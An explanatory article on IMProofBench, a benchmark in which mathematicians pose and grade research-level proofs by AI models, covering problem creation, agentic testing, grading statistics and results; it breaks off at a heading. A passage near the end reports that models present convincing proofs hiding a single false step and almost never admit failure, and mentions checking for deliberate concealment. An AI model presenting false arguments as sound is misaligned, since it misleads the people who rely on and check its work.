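# IMProofBench: a benchmark of research-level mathematical proofs written and graded by mathematicians

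## What IMProofBench is and how its problems are made

IMProofBench is a benchmark of how well AI models write research-level mathematical proofs. Working mathematicians supply the problems, and a model answers each one with a proof. A mathematician, usually the one who posed the problem, then grades the proof. Johannes Schmitt, Gergely Bérczi, Jasper Dekoninck, Jeremy Feusi and Tim Gehrunger run the project from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. They published a first version with 39 problems in autumn 2025 and a second with 77 on 10 July 2026.

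A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Most mathematics benchmarks are final-answer benchmarks, in which every question has one definite answer, such as a number, and a short program checks whether the model found it. This method is fast and cheap, but a lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound argument because nobody reads the argument. Research mathematicians mostly produce proofs, which are arguments that establish step by step why a statement must hold.

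A benchmark also loses its value once it is saturated, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. It can lose its value earlier through contamination, when its problems or their solutions end up in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce an answer from memory.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) describes existing benchmarks as confined to final-answer questions and high-school competition problems. Schmitt had already made the case for proofs in a white paper of the same name from spring 2025. Mathematicians who use language models in their research run into faulty logic and invented results, and a test that requires the whole argument exposes both. Final-answer questions also put abstract fields such as set theory and logic at a disadvantage, because their results are seldom numbers. Schmitt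 decided against using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line, because much current research was hard to express in it and models had seen little of it in training. Both objections were based on the tools available in early 2025.

Reading proofs takes experts a long time, so each problem has two parts. The main question asks for a full proof or derivation, which a person marks from 0 to 3. The subquestions are follow-ups that each have one definite answer, which a program checks. Ideally, Schmitt wanted subquestions that a model could answer perfectly if and only if it had fully solved the main question.

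Scientific American uses the name "IMProofBench" for an AI system that takes mathematics tests, rather than for the benchmark. Scientists at the same two universities built that system around a ChatGPT model. Nature describes the ETH team's system as a harness, meaning software that calls chatbots repeatedly and has them check one another's work.

### From an idea to an accepted problem

The organisers look for problem authors at conferences. In 2025 they held satellite events and poster sessions at the Helvetic Algebraic Geometry Seminar, at a workshop in Oberwolfach (a German mathematics research institute), and at a workshop on computation in algebraic geometry. Brainstorming sessions open with a short introduction to writing good questions. Participants then work alone or in small groups and get comments from the others as they go. The IMProofBench page for contributors suggests several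 sources for problems: a calculation from recent work that needed a clever insight, an "obvious" statement whose proof turns out to be hard, a self-contained lemma from a research project, or an oral exam question for an excellent student. Researchers produce such material in their ordinary work, so they don't have to invent a problem from scratch.

Authors write their drafts on the project's website, in a form with fields for the main question, a sample solution and the subquestions. Reviewers and graders later use the sample solution as a reference. Each subquestion comes with its expected answer and a short justification, and authors can give harder ones more points. They can also try the draft on a current model for free. In the first version, the website offered up to 20 attempts a day with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. By the second version, the trial model was GPT-5.5.

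Four guidelines govern the content:

- The difficulty should be at PhD level, suitable for a research paper, an advanced seminar or the oral exam of a graduate course.
- The solution should need real insight, so that neither pattern matching nor a standard algorithm is enough.
- The main question should call for a complete mathematical argument and not merely a number.
- The problem should have two or three subquestions with unique answers. The second version softens this to "ideally" two or three.

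The organisers also warn authors against textbook exercises, even those from graduate texts, computations that mathematical software can do directly, and questions a model could answer by guessing. One example subquestion in the guidelines, whether a statement is true for n = 5, is somewhat at odds with the last warning, because a random guess would be right half the time.

Once the author submits the draft, an administrator looks it over and invites an outside expert by email to review it. According to the invitation, the review should take 10 to 30 minutes for most problems. The expert checks that the wording is unambiguous and the solution correct, and may suggest improvements, such as further subquestions. The expert then recommends acceptance, asks for a revision, or declares the problem unsuitable, in which case the website returns it to draft status. The author can reply and revise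 in every case, and the same expert or a new one reviews the problem again before the administrators approve it for use.

Half an hour is not long for checking a research-level solution, so some errors will get through, as Schmitt expected. According to the white paper, answer keys in machine-learning benchmarks typically have error rates of 5 to 10%, but human graders should catch many such mistakes later, when a model finds the correct solution and its argument convinces them. Automatic checking would not catch these mistakes, because a program marks a correct answer wrong whenever the stored answer is wrong.

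The organisers decide whether to accept a draft without considering whether a model solves it. If they admitted only problems that current models fail, low scores at launch would result from the selection and would be little evidence of how models perform on research mathematics in general. But the contributors' page advises authors to refine a draft after seeing the model's response "to ensure appropriate difficulty", and an author who sees the trial model solve a problem at once may well make it harder or drop it. Some filtering therefore probably happens before a problem reaches the organisers. Since the trial models came from OpenAI, any such filtering would lower the scores of OpenAI's models more than those of their rivals.

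### Rewards and privacy

Contributors are not paid, but they get free access to a leading model while they work on a question, and they become co-authors of the papers about the benchmark. They also keep the rights to their problems and can withdraw a question if they find that it leads to publishable research. This removes one reason for mathematicians to hold back good material.

The problem set is private, and the most obvious reason is to avoid contamination. Schmitt gave two more. A company with access to a benchmark could run it repeatedly while developing a model and use the results to guide its design, raising the score without a matching gain in ability. Also, some mathematicians do not want to speed up AI development and would hesitate to write what amounts to training material, whereas private problems can measure progress without contributing much to it.

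The problems cannot be kept completely secret, because each test, and each trial run on the website, sends the problem to the company whose model is being tested. Schmitt planned to rely on the companies' data-deletion policies, seek legal assurances where necessary, and put a marker string in the files so that a leak into training data could be detected. Expert grading gives some further protection, since a company that obtained the problems would still need mathematicians to score the proofs.

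Keeping the problems private also leaves outsiders with little to inspect. To make up for this, Schmitt and colleagues promised in the first version of the paper to release the code for the website and testing framework before 30 November 2025, along with a growing collection of open sample problems. They appear not to have done so. The second version omits the promise and still lists sample problems as a future plan, and no public repository can be found. The public can see only a handful of examples in the paper, in the white paper and on the contributors' page.

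### What the benchmark contains

| | First version (autumn 2025) | Second version (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 39 | 77 |
| Subquestions | 79 | 129 |
| Problem authors | 23 | 44 |
| Open problems | 7 | 23 |

The benchmark roughly doubled in nine months, somewhat slower growth than the organisers had reason to expect. In autumn 2025 they had 30 more problems in the final stages of review and another 17 in advanced drafts, which together would have brought the total to 86. They aim to reach 150 to 300 problems in the long term. The average number of subquestions per problem fell from 2.0 to 1.7, in line with the softer guideline.

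Open problems grew fastest, from 18% of the set to 30%. IMProofBench defines an open problem more loosely than usual, as a question whose answer its author did not know when submitting it. These may be well-known unsolved questions or ones that nobody has yet spent much time on. Open problems help delay saturation, but they make quality control harder because the reviewer has no complete solution to check and the grader has none to compare answers with.

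Algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, dominates the collection because it is the organisers' own field. They wrote some of the problems and asked mainly colleagues in their networks for the rest. Schmitt had planned this for the pilot, to make use of existing contacts, and the conferences where the team recruited were mostly on algebraic geometry. The question templates on the contributors' page come from the same field. The organisers want broader coverage, but algebraic geometry was still overrepresented in the second version. A score on IMProofBench is therefore better evidence about a model's ability in algebraic geometry and neighbouring fields than in, say, analysis or probability.

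### A sample problem: counting stable graphs

One problem from the benchmark is public in full, with its solution and an account of how four models approached it. The problem comes from the study of moduli spaces of curves, a part of algebraic geometry, but solving it requires only counting.

A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. Two vertices may share several edges, and an edge may be a loop that joins a vertex to itself. A stable graph is a connected graph in which every vertex is labelled with a whole number, zero or larger, and every vertex labelled zero has at least three edge-ends attached to it, with a loop counting as two. The genus g of the graph is the sum of the labels plus the number of independent cycles (the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus one). In the main question, the models had to find a closed formula, valid for every g from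 2 upwards, for the number of different stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges. The question does not include the definitions, so the models had to supply them themselves.

The solution starts with a list of the possible shapes, which are connected graphs with three edges and no numbers. The next step is to count the ways to place numbers on the vertices of each shape, without counting mirror images or rotations twice. A shape with V vertices has 4 − V independent cycles, so the numbers must add up to g − 4 + V. For g = 4, this sum is V.

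| Vertices | Shape | Stable graphs of genus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three loops | 1 |
| 2 | Three parallel edges | 2 |
| 2 | Two parallel edges, a loop at one vertex | 2 |
| 2 | One edge, two loops at the same vertex | 2 |
| 2 | One edge, a loop at each vertex | 2 |
| 3 | Triangle | 1 |
| 3 | Path with one edge doubled | 3 |
| 3 | Path with a loop at one end | 3 |
| 3 | Path with a loop in the middle | 2 |
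| 4 | Path | 1 |
| 4 | Star with three arms | 2 |

The star shows how the counting works. The numbers on its four vertices must add up to 4. Each outer vertex has only one edge-end, so its number must be at least 1, while the centre has three and can have 0. Either all four vertices have 1, or the centre has 0 and the outer vertices have 1, 1 and 2. The star therefore contributes two graphs, since it does not matter which outer vertex has the 2. The whole column adds up to 21.

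Chan (2010), in *Combinatorics of the tropical Torelli map*, reached the same number by a different method. Chan started with the largest stable graphs of each genus, in which every vertex carries a zero and has exactly three edge-ends, and had a computer shrink their edges one at a time, discarding duplicates. The results include 21 graphs with three edges in genus 4 and 34 in genus 5.

The table has 11 shapes, of which one has a single vertex, four have two vertices, four have three, and two have four. Schmitt and colleagues write that there are 10, but 11 is correct. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the same total in *Number of independent polynomial invariants of symmetric matrix of order n*, a sequence that also counts connected graphs of this kind by their edges. The miscount does not affect the published formula, which correctly gives 21 for genus 4 and 34 for genus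 5.

That formula begins with g³/9 + 7g²/8, and its remaining terms depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6, which makes it a quasi-polynomial. The cubic term comes from the path and the star with four vertices, where four numbers must add up to g. Three of them can be chosen freely, so the count grows like the cube of g. The dependence on remainders comes from the symmetries of the shapes. The formula fails for genus 2, where it gives 3 but the true count is 2, because three loops on one vertex already make a graph of genus 3. The subquestions ask for the counts at g = 3, 8 and 10,000, which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276. A model can find the first by listing graphs, but there are far too many to list for the last.

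GPT-5 identified the correct approach, summing over shapes, in its first reasoning step and computed the first values in Python. It then derived from theory that the answer had to be a cubic quasi-polynomial with period 6, fitted the coefficients separately for each remainder modulo 6, and found that g = 2 had to be treated separately. Schmitt and colleagues judged the solution perfect and almost identical to the author's approach.

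xAI's Grok 4 made two attempts. In one it found an expression quickly, computed some values and searched for them in the OEIS without success. It then submitted a very short sketch whose formula still contained a sum of g − 2 terms, which is less simple than the question intended. In the other it downloaded textbooks on graph theory and moduli spaces, failed to install the software it needed to convert them to text, gave up on them, and submitted a mostly correct answer with small errors in one term.

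Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 combined counting by hand with calculations in SageMath, a free mathematics program, but it missed some shapes and got even the two-vertex graphs wrong.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct values 2, 9 and 21 for genus 2, 3 and 4, but then asserted without justification that the formula must be quadratic and based its answer on that. Some quadratic or straight line fits any three such values, so the fit was not evidence that the formula was quadratic. The quadratic through these values predicts 38 for genus 5, where the true count is 34, so calculating one more value would have exposed the mistake. Gemini still earned partial credit on the subquestions because its count for genus 3 was right.

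## How a model is tested and how its proof is graded

IMProofBench tests models in an agentic setup, where they work on a problem over many steps and can run code, use mathematical software and search the web before they answer. Schmitt and colleagues wanted conditions close to those of a working mathematician, who would also look up a theorem or check a guess by computer. They run the tests in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating language models.

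### A test run from start to finish

A run opens with a message that explains the project, the tools and the limits, followed by the main question. The message asks for a detailed mathematical argument and mentions that experts, often including the problem's author, will grade it. The model then works in turns. In each turn it can write out its reasoning, call a tool and read the result. Four tools are available for this work:

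- Python, with the usual libraries for numerical and symbolic calculation.
- A command line on an isolated Linux system, with specialist programs such as GAP for group theory and Singular for polynomial equations. Lean is there too, although the answers are in ordinary mathematical prose.
- SageMath, with an added package for moduli spaces of curves, the field behind the stable-graph problem.
- Web search. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use their own companies' search, while Gemini models use an outside service called Tavily.

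Each tool call can use up to 15 minutes and 8 GB of memory. Variables disappear after each Python or SageMath call, so to reuse a result, a model has to save it in a file or compute it again.

The model may spend 300,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the main question and 100,000 on each subquestion. Reasoning, visible text and code all count, and a status message shows the model how much it has used. In the first version, models almost always finished well below these limits. Models with the same budget could still differ in how long they reasoned. Some had a much lower cap on how long they could reason at a stretch: 31,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5, the team set the reasoning effort to "high" instead of giving a number.

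The model finishes the main question by calling a fifth tool, "submit". Only the submitted text counts as its answer, so the model can try ideas and drop them without penalty. However, a good argument is lost if the model leaves it out of the submission. Grok 4 often submitted little more than a result, despite repeated instructions to give a full proof, and its graders often could not tell how it had reached that result.

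The subquestions follow one at a time in the same conversation. The model still has access to what it wrote earlier, but not necessarily to its hidden reasoning, so the opening message advises it to write down anything it may need later.

In the first version, the message between stages included congratulations and the sentence "You have successfully completed the previous question," whether the submission was right or wrong. A model with a wrong formula so received false confirmation just before it had to apply the formula. A neutral message would have given it more reason to check.

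### Whether the tools help

Schmitt and colleagues describe several runs from the first version in which the logs show that the answer depended on one calculation or source the model obtained with its tools. GPT-5 used GAP to look up entries in the character table of a sporadic group, one of the 26 exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. Grok 4 solved a counting problem by using SageMath to compute the exponential of a power series and reading off a coefficient. In another run, Grok 4 downloaded a research paper, forced the installation of a package that converts PDF files to text, and found the information it needed.

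The models were less skilful with specialist software. They often wrote commands that the programs could not parse, and after repeated failures they sometimes wrote their own Python version of the method instead. Claude Opus 4.1 occasionally used Python to take notes, filling scripts with comments and fixed text instead of calculations.

For the second version, the team compared the agentic setup with an ordinary conversation without tools, counting only the final answers to the subquestions. Grok 4 gained 14.4 percentage points from the agentic setup, GPT-5.2 gained 10.4 and GPT-5 gained 2.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9. The changes for GPT-5 and Gemini are small enough to be chance. If all 129 subquestions count equally, each is worth about 0.8 points, so GPT-5's gain amounts to three or four answers and Gemini's loss to roughly one.

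The team also tried the tools on GPT-5 in separate combinations:

| Tools available to GPT-5 | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9% |
| Web search | 60.3% |
| Web search and code interpreter | 50.4% |

Web search alone raised accuracy by 8.4 points, but adding the code interpreter (a tool that lets the model write and run programs) eliminated that gain. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on code when it is available, and computes where it should reason. This is a hypothesis, since the scores show only that accuracy fell, not why.

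On easier mathematics, a code interpreter can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models with and without one on 1,000 competition problems, chosen so that Python would help but not be enough to solve them. With code, GPT-5's share of correct final answers rose from 67.5% to 71.9%. But among the problems it answered correctly, its solutions left out 43.8% of the steps in the reference solution with code, against 38.8% without. An AI judge that compared the two kinds of solution preferred the one written without code 56% of the time. The typical fault was to check many cases by computer and treat the pattern as proved. For most of the models, reasoning deteriorated further as they made more tool calls.

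One reason for caution is that the judge was GPT-5 itself, and it preferred the solutions written with code for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. More importantly, code raised GPT-5's accuracy on the competition problems but lowered accuracy on IMProofBench. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that code displaces reasoning on all problems but reduces correct answers only on those that computation cannot solve, which IMProofBench's guidelines favour.

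If final answers can improve while the reasoning behind them gets worse, as in the experiment by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, IMProofBench's comparison of final answers cannot show whether tools lead to better proofs. To find out, mathematicians would have to grade two sets of proofs from the same model, one written with tools and one without.

### The grading form

Mathematicians grade proofs from only some of the models. In the first version, ten models answered the subquestions, but the graders read proofs from only five: GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

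The grader, normally the problem's author, works through all the answers to one problem on a single web page, with the question and sample solution on the left, the model's answer in the middle and the form on the right. The main item on the form is the progress score:

- 0: no progress towards a solution
- 1: minor progress
- 2: major progress, with substantial work completed
- 3: a complete solution

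The team ranks models mainly by this score. In the white paper, Schmitt had planned a finer marking scheme for each problem, which would distribute 100 points, with partial credit and deductions for particular kinds of mistake. The four-step scale is quicker to use, and authors don't have to write a scheme. But its short definitions don't settle how to grade a common kind of proof, one that is right in substance but skips a small step. One grader might give it 3 and another 2. The scale in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, has six levels, including one at 0.9 out of 1 for proofs with weaknesses in presentation.

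Below the score, the grader fills in eight marks with "true", "false" or "not sure". Four record errors and four record achievements.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Incorrect logic | A step in the argument does not follow |
| Hallucination | The answer cites a theorem, paper or result that does not exist |
| Calculation error | The arithmetic or algebra is wrong |
| Conceptual error | The answer misunderstands a mathematical concept at a basic level |
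| Understanding | The answer correctly identifies what it has to prove or calculate |
| Correct result | The final answer is right, whatever the quality of the proof |
| Insight | The answer contains a creative or new approach |
| Usefulness | The answer would help someone learning the topic |

Graders can choose "not applicable" for the correct result when a problem is open-ended or nobody knows the answer. They can also keep notes on their own rules, for example that mistakes with matrices count as calculation errors and mistakes with theory as faulty logic. The notes help each grader stay consistent across answers, but because graders write their own rules, the boundaries between the marks probably vary from grader to grader.

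The grading form hides which model wrote which answer until the grader has finished with every answer to the problem. It labels the answers A, B, C and so on, in a different random order for each grader. Hiding the names matters because the project received free credits from xAI and Google, two of the companies whose models it tests.

The anonymity is imperfect, since a grader who has seen Grok 4's very short answers may recognise the next one. Authors could try their drafts on GPT-5 in the first version, so they may remember how it approached their problem and recognise an OpenAI model. It is hard to guess whether this makes them more generous or stricter.

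### How far two graders agree

In the first version, one person decided each score, and the team planned to study grader agreement later. It did so for the second version by having other graders mark answers to 43 questions again, which produced 144 pairs of judgements, each pair on the same answer.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same progress score | 56.2% |
| Progress scores at most one point apart | 89.6% |
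| Same verdict on one of the eight marks | 66.7% to 93.7%, depending on the mark |

In the main text of the second version, Schmitt and colleagues report that graders agreed within one point about 90% of the time. This is a lenient measure on a scale with only four steps. Two people who picked scores at random, with equal chances for each, would land within one point of each other 62.5% of the time and on the same score 25% of the time. The real graders did much better on both measures, but the percentages imply that they gave the same score to about 81 of the 144 answers, differed by one point on about 48 and differed by two or three points on about 15.

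The headline percentages count only complete solutions, so a one-point disagreement between graders affects them only when one gives a 3 and the other a 2. The choice of grader then decides whether the model is counted as having solved the problem. Neither percentage distinguishes this case from a disagreement between 1 and 0, which leaves the headline figure unchanged.

The agreement figures for the eight marks need similar care, because graders may agree on a mark simply because it rarely applies. If two graders each ticked a mark on a random 5% of answers, they would still agree about 90% of the time.

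*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for a stricter kind of agreement. It collects more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly of olympiad-style problems, judged by former olympiad contestants. (Dekoninck is also one of the organisers of IMProofBench.) About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Judges could only mark a proof correct or incorrect, so a near miss did not count as agreement. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Agreement within one point on IMProofBench does not support such an estimate.

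These numbers bear on the objection that each problem's author is its only regular grader. An author may prefer one method and undervalue another, or may read an answer too quickly, and nobody routinely checks the scores. Schmitt and colleagues reply that the second graders in their study did not know the results that the answers cited. On this view, much of the disagreement reflects the second graders' limited knowledge of the topic, and the author's score is the better one.

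The reply is plausible for research mathematics, because a model's mistake is often a single false step presented as a "well-known result", which a specialist is far more likely to notice. But knowing the material does not prevent oversights. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus graded competition problems, with official solutions where these existed, and Dekoninck and colleagues still traced most disagreements between judges to errors that one judge had missed. Problem authors probably miss some errors too, and their advantage is smaller on the 23 open problems, which had no known answer.

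Other projects have used more graders. In *QEDBENCH*, two experts graded each problem independently where possible, a third settled disagreements, and the 48 graders spent more than 1,000 hours in total. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had two people grade over 40% of their competition solutions and discussed every gap of more than one point. *RMA* (2026) used at least three experts for each research problem from the First Proof project. IMProofBench could limit the extra work by seeking a second opinion only where the problem's author gives a 2 or a 3, since those scores determine the headline figures.

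Single grading distorts the percentages more than the comparisons between models. The same person normally grades all the answers to a problem, so a strict author lowers every model's percentage without necessarily changing the ranking.

### Estimating the missing grades

This protection weakens when some answers have no grade, as in the second version. If a model's answers to several hard problems are ungraded, a simple average over its remaining problems makes it look too strong. The team therefore estimates the missing scores with the partial credit model, a statistical method from educational testing for exams in which an answer can be partly right.

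The method assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each problem, both on the same scale, and chooses these numbers to fit the grades that people did give. It then calculates how likely each progress score is for an answer without a grade. The probability of score k, where k is 0, 1, 2 or 3, is

P(k) = exp(Sₖ) / [exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + exp(S₃)]

with S₀ = 0 and

Sₖ = (θ − b − τ₁) + … + (θ − b − τₖ).

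Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. The thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ describe how hard it is to get from a score of 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, relative to b. exp(x) is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, and dividing by the sum in the square brackets makes the four probabilities add up to 1. When θ − b equals a threshold, the scores on either side of it are equally likely.

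Suppose the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. For an AI model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty, θ − b is 0, so S₁ = 1, S₂ = 1 + 0 = 1 and S₃ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For an AI model one unit stronger, the three sums are 2, 3 and 3.

| Progress score | Probability, ability equal to difficulty | Probability, one unit stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 41.4% |
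| 3 | 13.4% | 41.4% |
| Expected score | 1.5 | 2.22 |

The expected score is the average of the four scores, weighted by their probabilities. One extra unit of ability raises the expected score by about half but triples the chance of a complete solution. A modest error in a model's estimated ability can therefore greatly change the estimate of how many problems it has fully solved.

The method corrects for the difficulty of the problems on which a model was graded. If each problem has one grader, it also corrects for strictness, because a strict author's problem is estimated to be more difficult. But it uses a single ability for each model across all of mathematics, so a model that is strong in combinatorics and weak in algebraic geometry gets estimates that are too low in the first field and too high in the second. The estimates can also be biased if graders tend to skip a particular kind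 of answer, such as long, confusing ones that are usually wrong.

The headline percentages in the second version therefore combine mathematicians' grades with estimates from a statistical model. Schmitt and colleagues do not state what share of the grades is missing, so readers cannot tell how much of any percentage is estimated.

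## What the models scored and where they failed

In autumn 2025, the best model on IMProofBench fully solved about one problem in five. In July 2026, a newer model from the same company solved about half of a larger set. The table gives the main scores that Schmitt and colleagues published with each version.

| Version | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First version (autumn 2025) | Complete solutions | GPT-5 22%, Grok 4 19%, Claude Opus 4.1 3% |
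| First version (autumn 2025) | Final answers | Grok 4 52%, GPT-5 42% |
| Second version (10 July 2026) | Complete solutions | GPT-5.4 49%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 32% |
| Second version (10 July 2026) | Final answers, on the 45 problems scored both ways | GPT-5.4 75% |

These scores are for single models, not for systems built around them, such as the one in *ProofCouncil* (2026). The July scores appear to be the latest public ones, although the companies have since released stronger models.

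GPT-5.4 made some progress on 42% of the problems without solving them completely, and made no progress on another 9%.

### How much the scores rose

The scores of 22% and 49% are not directly comparable, because the test changed along with the models. About half of the problems in the second version are new and may be easier or harder than the old ones. The second version also has a larger share of open problems, which should have lowered scores. In addition, it fills in missing grades with statistical estimates, which explains the score of 46%. A simple count out of 77 problems could not give that figure, since 35 solved problems would round to 45% and 36 to 47%.

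GPT-5 took both tests, which can help separate the two effects. It scored 42% on final answers in the first version and 54.5% on the larger set. The new subquestions may therefore be easier, but the team gives credit for partly correct sets of answers only some of the time, so the two scores may have been calculated differently. If they are comparable, GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5 on final answers is about 20 points rather than 33. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.4's 75% covers only 45 problems. Schmitt and colleagues give GPT-5's proof score on the larger set only in a chart, but it is a better baseline for GPT-5.4 than the old 22% because both models' scores cover the same 77 problems.

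The first version's ranking also depends on very few problems. Some of the 39 problems were probably still ungraded, because no whole number of problems out of 39 rounds to 22% or 19%. The published percentages fit 8, 7 and 1 complete solutions out of 36 or 37 problems, or 7, 6 and 1 out of 32. In each case, GPT-5 completely solved one more problem than Grok 4.

If the 36 problems were a random sample of similar research problems, GPT-5's 8 solutions would give a 95% range of about 12% to 38% for its true success rate, and Grok 4's range would be 10% to 35%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the first version does not show which model was better at proofs. Claude Opus 4.1's range, under 1% to 14%, barely overlaps with GPT-5's.

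The larger second set narrows these ranges somewhat. If graders had marked all 77 answers, GPT-5.4's range would be about 38% to 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 35% to 57%. Some grades were estimated instead, which adds uncertainty. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini by about two problems, a gap that one strict or generous grader could reverse. Its lead of about 13 problems over Claude Opus 4.6 is much less likely to be due to chance.

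The ranges for GPT-5 in the first version and GPT-5.4 in the second barely touch, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But these calculations account only for chance in which problems were included, not for a systematic change in difficulty.

### Final answers and proofs

In the first version, Grok 4 led by ten points on final answers but came second on proofs. It used almost three times as many reasoning tokens as the other models, yet wrote very short submissions, so graders often had little to assess. Its proof score may therefore reflect how it presents its work as well as how well it reasons. The lower score is still fair from a user's point of view, because users can't check an argument that the model leaves out.

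Schmitt and colleagues found a correlation between final-answer results and proof grades of 0.45 in the first version and 0.51 in the second. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation in proof grades that a straight-line prediction from final-answer results can explain, which is about 20% and 26% respectively. The increase is too small to show that the two measures are converging.

The true connection is probably somewhat stronger than these figures. Graders sometimes give the same answer different progress scores, and such random differences weaken any correlation. Grok 4's short answers probably also lowered the first figure, because they could combine a correct result with a proof that nobody could follow.

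Even so, scores on final answers and proofs can differ, because a model can often answer a subquestion about a small case by listing the possibilities, without finding the general argument. In the stable-graph problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned credit for the correct count in genus 3 although its general formula was wrong. Final answers are useful for a first comparison of many models, but a higher score on them is weak evidence that a model is better at proofs.

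GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and 49% on proofs, but part of this 26-point gap may come from the choice of problems. The final-answer score covers only the 45 problems with both kinds of result. Open problems are probably less common among them, because an author who does not know the solution will find it harder to write subquestions with definite answers.

### Which errors the graders found

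Logical errors were the most common in the first version. Models introduced assumptions without justification or claimed that one statement implied another when it did not. Graders found such errors in nearly 80% of Claude Opus 4.1's answers and, in the second version, in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

The share of solutions with conceptual errors fell even more sharply, from almost half in the first version to 10% in the second. Schmitt and colleagues describe the worst of these errors as mistakes that a professional in the field would be unlikely to make. This comparison is as imperfect as the one between the headline scores, because the problems, the models and many of the graders had changed. But a drop this large is hard to explain unless the models improved.

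Logical and conceptual errors don't account for every failure. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% of the problems and made logical errors in 40% of its answers, so at least 28% of its answers were incomplete but contained no logical error. Some of these may have been sound but unfinished arguments.

Invented results were also frequent in the first version, where graders found them in half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Calculation errors were rare, partly because the problems mainly require proofs and partly because models could use tools for arithmetic.

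The graders also found that most models understood the questions, even though many of the questions used highly specialised concepts. The leading models could often find the relevant result in the published literature, but had trouble with obscure sources that human experts often use, such as private lecture notes. Graders marked about half of GPT-5's answers as useful and almost half as showing some creativity. The models found one correct solution that a grader had not known, although the grader considered it fairly fundamental.

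The usefulness mark on the form records whether an answer would help someone learning the topic, so it is better evidence that GPT-5 could support a student than that it could contribute to research. Schmitt and colleagues interpret the mark as evidence that models can help expert mathematicians, but a clear explanation of standard material could help a learner and be of little use to a specialist.

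### Convincing proofs with one false step

Wrong proofs on IMProofBench often look right because the error is worded confidently and the rest of the argument is sound. The error is typically a single false claim or an extra assumption that makes the problem much easier.

Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut separately, which makes the common practice of checking an answer with a second model less reliable. Suppose two models each accept a particular false step 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it only 4% of the time. If they have the same weakness, both may accept it up to 20% of the time, and at 20% the second model never catches the first one's error.

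Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception, in which a model identifies an error while reasoning and then conceals it in its answer. This offers limited reassurance because the companies often withhold their models' full reasoning.

The models also almost never reported that they had failed to find a proof. Even on the open problems, they nearly always gave a definite answer. Mathematicians strongly prefer an honest report of failure to a convincing but false proof, because they may spend hours looking for the mistake in the proof.

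The test gives models little reason to report failure. The opening message does not say that they can report finding no proof, and the conversation moves on only after the model submits something. A blank answer and a worthless proof would both get a progress score of 0, but an unsuccessful attempt might earn a 1 or a 2, so a model loses nothing by always trying. To measure how well models detect their own failures, the organisers could score false proofs lower than abstentions and tell models that they may abstain.

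Models almost never abstained on IMProofBench, which may be partly due to the benchmark's instructions. In other settings, a basic model given an unsolved problem may say it is too hard, or may invent a solution or a citation, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

### The open problem that GPT-5 solved

No model had solved any of the open problems when the first version of the paper appeared. In the second version, Schmitt and colleagues report that GPT-5 became the first to solve one of the 23 open problems, in December 2025. If that was still the only open problem solved by July 2026, then almost all of GPT-5.4's complete solutions were to the 54 problems with known answers, and it solved roughly 70% of those.

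The problem was one of Schmitt's own. *Extremal Descendant Integrals on Moduli Spaces of Curves* (Schmitt, 2025) describes how AI models helped find the conjecture and then proved it.

A curve in this field can be pictured as a surface with g holes (g is called the genus) and n marked points. Each point in the moduli space represents one such curve, so moving through the space means changing the curve's shape. The space has dimension d = 3g − 3 + n. Each marked point has a ψ-class, which measures how the curve's direction at that point twists as the curve changes. Multiplying d of these classes together, with repeats allowed, gives a single number called an intersection number. The Witten–Kontsevich theorem connects these numbers to a family of differential equations.

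Each exponent e₁, …, eₙ is the number of times the corresponding ψ-class appears in the product, so the exponents add up to d. Schmitt asked which exponents make the intersection number largest. The conjecture was that balanced exponents do, meaning that no two differ by more than 1.

In genus 0 this follows from a known formula:

(n − 3)! / (e₁! · … · eₙ!)

With six marked points, the exponents add up to 3. The choice (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives 3, and the balanced choice (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives 6. No such formula exists in higher genus, so the conjecture needed a different argument.

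Schmitt found the question at an event on AI-assisted mathematics at ETH Zurich, while looking for a small test case for OpenEvolve, a program that uses a language model to improve candidate solutions step by step. Claude Opus 4.5, used to help set up the project, identified the pattern in genus 0, and the search soon settled on balanced exponents. Several colleagues confirmed that the conjecture was open, and Schmitt submitted it to IMProofBench.

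#### How the proof works

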